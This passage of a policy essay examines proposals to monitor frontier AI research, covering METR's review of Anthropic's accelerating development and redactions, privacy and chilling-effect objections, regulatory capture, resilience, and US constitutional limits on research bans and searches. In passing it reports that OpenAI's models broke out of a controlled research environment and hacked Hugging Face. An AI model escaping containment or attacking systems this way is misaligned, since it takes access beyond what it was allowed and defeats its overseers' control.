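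METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company was developing AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how scores on these tasks relate to wider real-world ability.

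The estimate relies mainly on an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A regulator who counted only training operations could therefore have missed the change. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw signs that it might soon.

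The project lasted 78 days. A review that long would fit within a 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei suggests for the law, but not within a 60-day wait or Anthropic's voluntary 14 days. Permanent evaluators who already knew the company could presumably work faster, but they would still need time to study a new model before the company used it in its research.

### How independent were the evaluators?

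METR was able to correct a claim in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report only because it had access to a private version. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up of its research from AI but put it at less than double. In private, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

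METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic when reviewing the company's risk reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in May, when it said the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion.

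METR also took no payment for the autumn assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work.

METR had much less control over its evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR negotiated the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that something important is missing, but they cannot check the main conclusion.

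Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a good reason not to publish it, particularly for anyone who wants to slow the field down, but it is not a reason to give the company the final say. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator who had read both versions could at least judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or only spared the company embarrassment.

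Anthropic also cancelled part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, one of the three things on which Anthropic had published figures in September. This check came closest to testing Dean and Larsen's idea. Whatever the reason for the cancellation, it shows that a company whose evaluators are there only by invitation can also decide what they examine.

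METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The same problem is likely to arise elsewhere, because few organisations can do this work and METR has also relied on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon for access to models. Brundage and colleagues, who include several METR staff, recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also warn that their two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible, and that an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

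METR's work suggests that outside evaluators can reach independent conclusions even when they depend on a company's goodwill. It gives much less reason to think they could if the company had something to hide. Amodei's proposed law would help by making access compulsory. To make the monitoring properly independent, the law would also have to stop companies from cancelling a check and give someone outside the company the right to read the evidence in full.

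## The case against: privacy, legitimacy and the abuse of power

Even an accurate monitoring regime would mostly monitor people who had broken no rule. Opponents object that these people would lose privacy and might abandon lawful research out of caution. They also fear that officials or companies would abuse the regime's powers, and they question who has the right to set it up.

### Reading the work of innocent people

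The code reviews, monitoring software and intelligence gathering that Scher lists would expose much more than research. A laptop that holds training code usually also holds messages about illness, quarrels with colleagues and applications for other jobs.

Monitoring would also expose ordinary users. To catch AI models doing banned research, programs would scan everything people ask models running on monitored chips and everything the models reply. That would include what people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, though almost none of these people are designing training algorithms.

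Because violations would be rare, even a good monitoring program would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences were doing banned research, and a program caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 violators and about 700 innocent people, so nearly nine in ten of the people whose files an inspector opened would have done nothing wrong.

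Scher suggests that programs could do most of the reading and pass only suspicious material to a person. He also counts intrusions on privacy against a method when he ranks his options, and he notes that some, such as whistleblower schemes, are minimally invasive. Automation would greatly reduce how much strangers read, but inspectors would still have to look into those 700 people. Scher and colleagues add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. That precedent does little to justify more monitoring to anyone who thinks existing surveillance goes too far.

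Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, fears that monitoring would have to spread to everyone. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that suggested licensing frontier developers. He argues that volunteers could train a large model by linking their home computers over the internet, so limits on compute would work only if the authority policed those computers as well. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into training across many sites because of the same danger. If that restriction worked, it would spare the general public but subject specialists to closer monitoring.

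### Lawful research near a vague boundary

Researchers may give up lawful work because they cannot tell where the banned area begins. An uncertain rule and a serious penalty are enough to cause this chilling effect. The draft treaty uses the vague terms "significantly" and "dramatically", and Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison. The five university researchers with eight chips would have to weigh a possible paper against a small chance of prosecution, and many people in their position would choose another topic.

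No country has yet monitored AI research in this way, so there is no direct evidence of the effect, but studies of internet users give some idea of it. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published a study of Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He tracked views of 48 terrorism-related articles over 32 months. Views fell abruptly after the revelations, by roughly 20–30% depending on the analysis, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards.

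Reading those articles was legal throughout. The study counts page views, so it cannot show why any particular reader stayed away. The effect on scientists might be smaller, since giving up a research project is a much greater sacrifice than not reading an encyclopedia article, or it might be larger, since scientists would face a specific penalty and the readers did not.

Governments have threatened lawful computer science before. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes how the US government used an arms export law to open a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

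Scher and colleagues hope their restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but they admit the rules might have to be somewhat broad within it. Scher also concedes that well-meaning officials could implement the rules badly and harm research they are meant to allow. His method relies on deterrence, and the fear that keeps people out of banned research will also drive some people away from neighbouring subjects.

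An authority could limit this damage by publishing examples of permitted projects and answering questions by a fixed deadline. It could also promise not to punish anyone who relied on its answers. These measures would not help with work whose importance nobody can judge until it is finished.

### Repression, espionage and control by a few

Tools for finding forbidden research could also be used to find and punish critics. Scher calls this a major risk. He writes that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use his methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and secrets could leak. His methods include sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who accepts. These might catch a real conspirator, but a dishonest agency could also use them to entrap a scientist whose politics it disliked. Employment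 records kept to reveal covert projects would also show which researchers had gone to work for an opposition party.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect such powers to grow. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and then paid access to the most capable ones. It might soon be deciding what research people could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop, which is a fair demand. MIRI's draft partly meets that demand by exempting specific applications, but the technical body could later redraw the categories.

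Espionage is a more ordinary danger, because some of the inspectors reading unpublished training code would come from a rival country. Keeping the most valuable material from them would reduce this risk but make violations easier to hide.

Howard is more concerned about the power of those who would be allowed to continue. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer, because nobody can guarantee that it cannot be used for harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must deny the public the model itself and allow only a restricted service. The company's staff still have the full model, and they can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster than outsiders can. If AI became extremely powerful, these people would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that was supposed to supervise them. Criminals and rival states would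 try to steal the weights, and ambitious people would try to take control of the companies.

Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of a similar "digital feudalism", in which users cannot properly inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, sees signs of this at Anthropic, which reversed a change to its models' behaviour after researchers complained that it had not told users. He objects more to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make than to the decision itself.

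Scher and colleagues reply that the current race concentrates power even more. Without an agreement, they expect a private company, possibly working with government agencies, to build superintelligence with minimal public oversight. Perhaps 1–10 people would then be in control. If the system obeyed them, it might give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from gaining that power until societies have worked out how to govern it.

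This is a good reply to Howard, because under a halt nobody could build the much stronger models that he fears a few companies would keep for themselves. His objection applies better to licensing, and to plans like Amodei's in which a few supervised companies keep advancing. But the reply does much less to justify the surveillance, because it compares the treaty with a race that soon ends in superintelligence, whereas someone who expects slower progress would compare it with ordinary competition between companies. And a government could use its monitoring powers against dissidents during the halt even if superintelligence later turned out to be impossible.

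Howard would regulate how people use models and leave development alone, since a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks first. A recent incident has weakened his case for leaving development alone. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Rules about products and customers would largely miss harm like this, which came from the company's own research, even though Howard could reply that running a model in a test is a form of use.

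### Who agreed to this, and who decides?

People could question a regime's right to issue orders even if it protected privacy, left lawful research alone and never abused its powers. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, appeals to a principle of liberal democracy, that a government needs better grounds for restricting its citizens than a disputed belief which some of them reasonably do not share.

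Critics argue that the belief in a coming AI catastrophe cannot justify restricting people who do not share it. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasts of extinction from AI have no comparable cases or precise model behind them, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. These critics therefore regard the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues cite as a collection of personal judgements.

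The lack of a reliable estimate doesn't mean the risk is small, and the public never consented to the risks that frontier companies are taking. If the danger is real, a government that waits for everyone to agree may be unable to correct its mistake. But the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction if someone imagined a bad enough disaster. Supporters of monitoring therefore still need evidence that can persuade people outside their circle.

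In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary". It restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. They treat these as matters of degree, and the more of them an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. Applied to three of the proposals and laws already described, the test gives different results:

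| Measure | Restricts before harm? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, it bans some training and research | Yes, including university researchers | Not if legislatures approve it, but an official could change the research rules for 30 days without the council |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes, the government could block training | Partly, since companies control their own models but not every user | No |
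| California's SB 53 | Only mildly, through plans and reports | Partly, for the same reason | No |

The second feature makes the most sense for misuse. A company that sells a useful tool is not directly responsible if a criminal abuses it. If the company's own AI agents attack someone's computers, it is much harder to argue that the company is not responsible.

A monitor's legitimacy also depends on who appoints it. Howard warns that an undemocratic licensing board with the final say over who may build such a technology could become the most powerful group in the world. MIRI's treaty would raise the same problem globally, because the United States and China would be the only initial members of its council. Scher and colleagues justify this on practical grounds, arguing that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement could work without them, and that a small council can change the rules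 quickly. Other powerful states might join later.

None of this explains why a researcher in Nairobi should obey a council on which Kenya has no vote. Kenya would have a representative in the division that classifies research, but either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Kenya could refuse to sign, but the plan allows economic sanctions against reluctant countries, so its consent would not be entirely free. Council members chosen by the other signatories would make the arrangement fairer but somewhat slower.

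### Regulatory capture

In the United States, the dispute over legitimacy has centred on the AI companies. The Trump adviser David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to its own advantage. In October 2025, he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

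He repeated the charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that risk assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small companies building many custom models could not. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller budget. If complying cost $5 million a year, it would take a tenth of a start-up's $50 million budget but only a thousandth of a $5 billion one.

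Sacks also thinks a federal AI regulator would create queues for approval and hold the United States back in its competition with China. In August he summed up his disagreement with Amodei by saying that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he considers it "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of the computing it needs. Kahn agrees with him on regulation. He notes that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He adds that some of China's AI laws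 are already stricter than American ones.

Exemptions answer most of the fixed-cost argument, provided that they are updated as the field advances. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier AI. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected the bill to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. His objection to the threshold was reasonable, since many well-funded start-ups can afford a training run of that size. A threshold based on annual research spending would largely meet this objection, so the two men disagree less about coverage than their language suggests.

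Critics who want stricter regulation also distrust the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the people beside them would eventually apply for those jobs. If the company's funders paid the evaluators equally well, he argues, they would no longer be independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

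Karpf accepts that monitors inside banks can work, because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's proposed law would partly answer this objection. METR's public criticism of Anthropic also suggests that capture is not inevitable.

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Companies would pay for the damage their products caused, and nobody would need to read their research. Europe is also moving in this direction, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability avoids most of the privacy problem and gives companies a reason to be careful. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the cause of a harm can be hard to establish, and that fear of lawsuits can discourage development. Compensation would also be worth little if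 the harm was as large as MIRI fears.

### What a threshold changes

Thresholds deal well with the objection that monitoring would cover too many people. A rule that covered only five or ten companies would leave nearly all academic work unmonitored. The five university researchers could keep their code and messages private, and would have no reason to avoid a promising idea.

A law that applied to only a few leading developers would leave open how closely the monitor looked at them. An evaluator with an employee's access might see the private messages of thousands of staff. Monitoring could also expose the conversations of millions of users. Dean and Larsen's compute accounts, for instance, would include transcripts of many customers' requests.

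A threshold also doesn't settle who appoints the monitor or what happens to the information. It could even worsen the concentration Howard worries about, if work above the threshold required a licence that newcomers struggled to obtain. Reporting duties like California's carry much less of this risk because they don't let officials decide who may compete.

### Resilience as an alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. They group the measures into four categories, and think three of these would help however AI develops. The first strengthens the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill through research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes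 systems. The third consists of direct protections, such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

The last category includes open models, wider access to AI for defenders, and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

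Resilience might mean using AI to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. It might also mean better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. These protections would work even against a terrorist who had never used AI. Restrictions on AI development depend on a single barrier, which could fail if one discovery made training much cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions would give defenders a little more time at most, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

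Their past example is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. It has been freely available and better than people at finding flaws for years, yet it mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. They acknowledge that the change was painful and that teenagers could at one point bring down major websites. They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with an order.

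Resilience is a good answer to misuse and would be worth funding under any of the regimes discussed here, but defenders still need monitoring to know which threats to prepare for. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. That early warning came from work inside the company, which chose to share it. Resilience offers less against an AI system that escapes human control, and Scher and colleagues doubt that any defence would be enough.

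### Safeguards against abuse

Scher and colleagues suggest limiting abuse through narrow powers, control shared between countries, and transparency. A narrow mandate would specify which work the monitor could examine and forbid officials from using what they found for other purposes, such as immigration cases or political investigations. Officials would also have to delete irrelevant material. These rules would be hard to enforce in a country without independent courts, because nobody could make the security services obey them.

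Shared control would require several bodies to approve an intrusive search, for example a domestic judge as well as the international authority. This makes it harder for one government to invent a violation, but it gives less protection to a critic whom all the approving bodies want to silence. Each extra approval also gives a real violator more time to hide the evidence.

A right of appeal would let researchers challenge a ban or an accusation before someone outside the agency responsible for it. Appeals would have to be quick, since a project that stops for a year may lose its staff and funding even if its appeal succeeds. The reviewers would also need access to any secret evidence, or they could do little more than take the agency's word.

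An expiry date would force governments to justify the regime again every few years. MIRI's treaty is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for ending it might include years of demonstrated success in making AI safe. An open-ended regime gives its officials an interest in finding that the danger continues. But if the whole treaty could lapse on a known date, a country might prepare to race when it did. A better compromise might be to let the most intrusive powers, such as searches and monitoring personal messages, expire unless legislatures renewed them, while the limits on large training runs remained in force.

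## What constitutional and human rights law allows

In a constitutional democracy, the courts that enforce safeguards against abuse could also strike down the monitoring regime. American and European law would probably let a government monitor a good deal of what happens to chips and inside large companies. The government would find it much harder to stop a scientist from publishing an idea, or to search a laptop because its owner works on AI.

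Most of the analysis of American law here comes from Mark and Scher. Their doubts about research bans deserve attention because both favour restricting dangerous AI, and Scher helped to write MIRI's draft treaty. A treaty would not remove the legal difficulty, because American courts do not let treaties override constitutional rights.

### Algorithms, weights and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, but not the model's weights. People write algorithms as text, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. Weights are billions of numbers that a program sets automatically and nobody discusses individually, and they are used to instruct a machine rather than to tell a person something.

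The main precedent concerns encryption. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in less than four pages of human-readable source code. The government told him he needed an export licence to publish it, and its later rules counted posting code on the open internet as exporting it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) held that these rules violated the First Amendment. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and that code does not lose its protection merely because it can also make a computer do something. She stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing.

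Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs directly, and write that the court refused to protect object code. But Fletcher left that question open, since Snuffle did not involve object code. Mark and Scher's conclusion about weights may well be right, but this case supports it less than they suggest.

One of the three judges dissented because he regarded encryption code as mainly a tool, which most people obtain to use rather than discuss. Later courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. Mark and Scher cite a prosecution for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions, and restrictions on code that helps people make untraceable guns.

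The Bernstein ruling doesn't bind any court today. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*), and the government relaxed its export rules before the panel could decide. As of September 2025, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software is speech (Mark and Scher, 2025).

If courts followed Fletcher's reasoning, the five university researchers with eight chips would have a strong claim to publish their new training method, because they work in an academic setting and want to explain an idea to others. A company might have a weaker claim, because courts give some kinds of commercial speech less protection. A ban on running the experiment would be easier to defend than a ban on writing about it, since operating a cluster of chips is mostly conduct rather than speech. MIRI's draft forbids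 conducting, publishing or teaching banned research.

### Stopping publication in advance

A prior restraint is a legal bar on speech before it happens, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that the government must prove publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation. Courts and scholars have often treated his words as the test for restraining publication on national security grounds.

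Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would lead to prior restraints of this kind. The constitutional problem arises when officials use the classification to stop someone from publishing, which classification alone does not do. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and the government still had to ask a court to block publication.

A government that only reads research is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that can veto a paper. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the US Army's surveillance of political activity because the plaintiffs said it discouraged them from speaking but showed no more specific harm. That ruling makes it difficult to challenge monitoring on free speech grounds alone. The prepublication review in Scher's catalogue would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

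Courts accept some licensing systems, but any delay must be short and have a fixed limit, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government usually has to justify the refusal. The encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. Fletcher also noted that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming their future applications.

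MIRI's draft has similar weaknesses. It sets no deadline for classifying a project and gives researchers no right to challenge the decision in court. Congress could add both protections for Americans. But the United States might break the treaty if an American judge then allowed a paper that the treaty's Research Controls division had banned.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about requiring government approval before a company releases a model. They argue that safety tests mainly concern dangerous conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a court agreed that the tests did not target particular messages, the government would only have to show that the tests were substantially related to an important public interest. Otherwise, it would have to meet the much harder standard of showing that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

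Even then, Mark and Scher think the government could win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a law that prevented an organisation from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, although the government had not shown that either group was about to attack the United States. The ruling helps a regulator who wants to act before a disaster, but it doesn't help much with research papers, because the law restricted help given to listed groups, whereas a scientist who publishes a training method addresses everybody.

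### Nuclear secrets and the H-bomb article

American law already has one rule that makes scientific ideas secret automatically. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, "restricted data" includes all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works out a new weapon design without any government information. The 1954 act let more of this information reach industry and told officials to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas where it was safe.

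Mark and Scher offer the act as a model for AI. Under an AI version, officials would not have to find and classify each discovery before it spread, but researchers would have to recognise when they had made a secret one. That is fairly easy if the subject is hydrogen bombs, but much harder if the secret category is training methods that "dramatically" reduce compute.

Only one case has directly tested the nuclear rule against the First Amendment. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication. Morland and his editors replied that the information was already public and that citizens needed it to debate nuclear policy.

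In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and skilled scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid false starts and build one sooner. He reasoned that a single basic concept could save a weapons programme a lot of time, citing French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, an error nobody noticed for about a year.

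Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing publication might result in nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk". Scher and colleagues defend low compute thresholds in much the same way.

His ruling left the validity of the born-secret rule undecided for several reasons. It was a preliminary order, for which the government had to show only that it was reasonably likely to win. Warren also found that the article contained important concepts that were not public, so he did not have to settle whether the government can suppress a new combination of entirely public facts. Then a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government gave up. The appeal ended in October with the Seventh Circuit's *United States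 v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a dismissal with no ruling on the law. The magazine published Morland's article the following month, according to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

A government that wanted to suppress an AI paper could borrow some of Warren's reasoning. A training algorithm might save a superintelligence project years of work, even though it is not enough to build superintelligence by itself. Warren also thought it vital that Congress had passed a specific law on nuclear data, because no such specific law had applied in the Pentagon Papers case. A specific law on AI research would help the government in the same way.

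The evidence would be much weaker, though. Nobody disputed that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities, and the secretaries of state and defence both told Warren that publication would harm national security. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. The government could also cite the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents, but they caused little damage and did not result from a published paper. If the five researchers found a way to cut training compute tenfold, the government would still have to prove that their paper itself would cause direct and immediate disaster, and on present evidence it would probably lose.

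Prosecuting people after publication would avoid a prior restraint, but a trial may force the government to reveal more of the secret, so officials often deal with leaks informally. When they do prosecute people for leaking nuclear weapons data, they often use the Espionage Act instead of the Atomic Energy Act.

### What Congress and the agencies would have to do

An American president could not create a comprehensive regime without Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make power companies shift from coal to other sources of energy. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude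 that no existing agency has the power to classify AI research or block a model's release, and that Congress would have to grant these powers explicitly.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reached much the same conclusion in a memo written while President Biden's order on AI was in force. It found several existing powers that could support part of a regime, such as export controls and conditions on federal funding. LawAI disagrees with Mark and Scher about the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports on large training runs. Mark and Scher think the act exists to increase the supply of defence goods and is a risky basis for restricting AI. LawAI considers the main public arguments against Biden's use of it legally dubious, although it finds open-ended reporting in peacetime unusual. The act therefore looks much more useful for collecting information than for stopping research.

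A new agency would also have to work quickly. A major federal rule normally goes to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, then to the public for 30 to 60 days of comment, and back to the budget office for up to another 90. These steps can take eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. The agency needs separate approval to ask ten or more people the same questions, and the steps Mark and Scher list for this add up to as much as 268 days.

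They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of this procedure. The request is reasonable for a field that changes within months, and the law already allows exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs. But public comment also lets universities warn officials that a definition of restricted research would stop harmless work. An agency that skipped this step would need to correct its mistakes quickly.

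Once a regime is running, anyone it deprives of a legal entitlement has a right to due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. To decide how much procedure is necessary, courts weigh the importance of what the person may lose, the risk of error and how much that risk would fall with better procedures, and the burden on the government.

A company would probably get a hearing before the government cancelled its training licence, as a driver usually does before losing a driving licence. A company that had never held a licence would have a weaker claim to a hearing. Mark and Scher therefore suggest licences that expire unless the government renews them. In an emergency the hearing can come afterwards, and courts have allowed officials to seize spoiled food on that basis. A thirty-day emergency change to the research rules might survive a legal challenge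 if affected laboratories got a prompt hearing, but the draft treaty does not provide for one.

### Inspecting a cloud company, a laboratory and a laptop

Mark and Scher do not discuss searches, which matter more to a monitoring regime than to the licensing and secrecy rules they have in mind. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. To look for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and specify what they may search.

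Safety inspections are easier to justify than criminal searches. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors also need a warrant if the occupant refuses to let them in, but they don't need evidence that a particular building is unsafe. A reasonable plan for inspecting the whole area is enough. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court allowed inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries if the government has a substantial interest, surprise inspections are necessary, and the law limits their time, place and scope.

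In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. Los Angeles let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and arrest owners who refused. The court struck down this rule by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. The city could still require hotels to keep the registers. The court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries, which the digital rights organisation EFF lists as alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Lower courts have applied the exception more broadly. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte*.

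A different line of cases covers records that a company holds about its customers. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that police needed no warrant for bank records or lists of dialled phone numbers, because customers had voluntarily given that information to the companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply this rule to records of a mobile phone's movements, which can reveal a great deal about a person's life.

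The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained about two hours of a suspect's location data from Google. The court held that obtaining the data was a search, however short the period, and compared the data to emails and documents that people keep on a company's servers but reasonably regard as their own. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the older rule for digital information.

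**A cloud provider**, which rents out computers, holds both kinds of information. Its records of how many chips each customer used, and when, resemble bank records. Congress could probably require the provider to keep them and hand them over, as long as the provider could challenge a demand before facing a penalty. The customer's code, data and conversations with a model are more like emails. An official would probably need a warrant to read them, and a permanent scan of everyone's exchanges could hardly meet that standard. The same limit would apply if the government ordered the provider to do the scanning, because courts treat a company that searches on the government's orders as the government's agent. Under Dean and Larsen's plan for compute accounts, a regulator could therefore collect usage totals much more easily than transcripts of conversations.

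**A company laboratory** can consent to inspection, as Anthropic did when it let METR in. If it refuses, a warrant based on a general inspection plan would probably be enough. Entry without a warrant depends on whether frontier AI counts as a closely regulated industry. The possible danger to the public is an argument that it does, and the industry's short history of regulation is an argument that it doesn't. A detailed federal law with clear limits on inspections would make the government's case much stronger.

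**A researcher's own laptop** has the strongest protection. Since 2014 police have generally needed a warrant even to search the phone of someone they have just arrested. Working in a field close to restricted research is not evidence of a crime, so a judge should refuse a warrant based on that alone. Requiring 70,000 conference attendees to run monitoring software on their personal computers would almost certainly be unconstitutional. An employer-owned computer is easier to monitor because the employer can often consent to a search.

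These rules would also affect the draft treaty's challenge inspections. If the owner of a suspected American site refused entry, officials would have 24 hours to persuade a judge to let them in, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough.

### Proportionality in Europe

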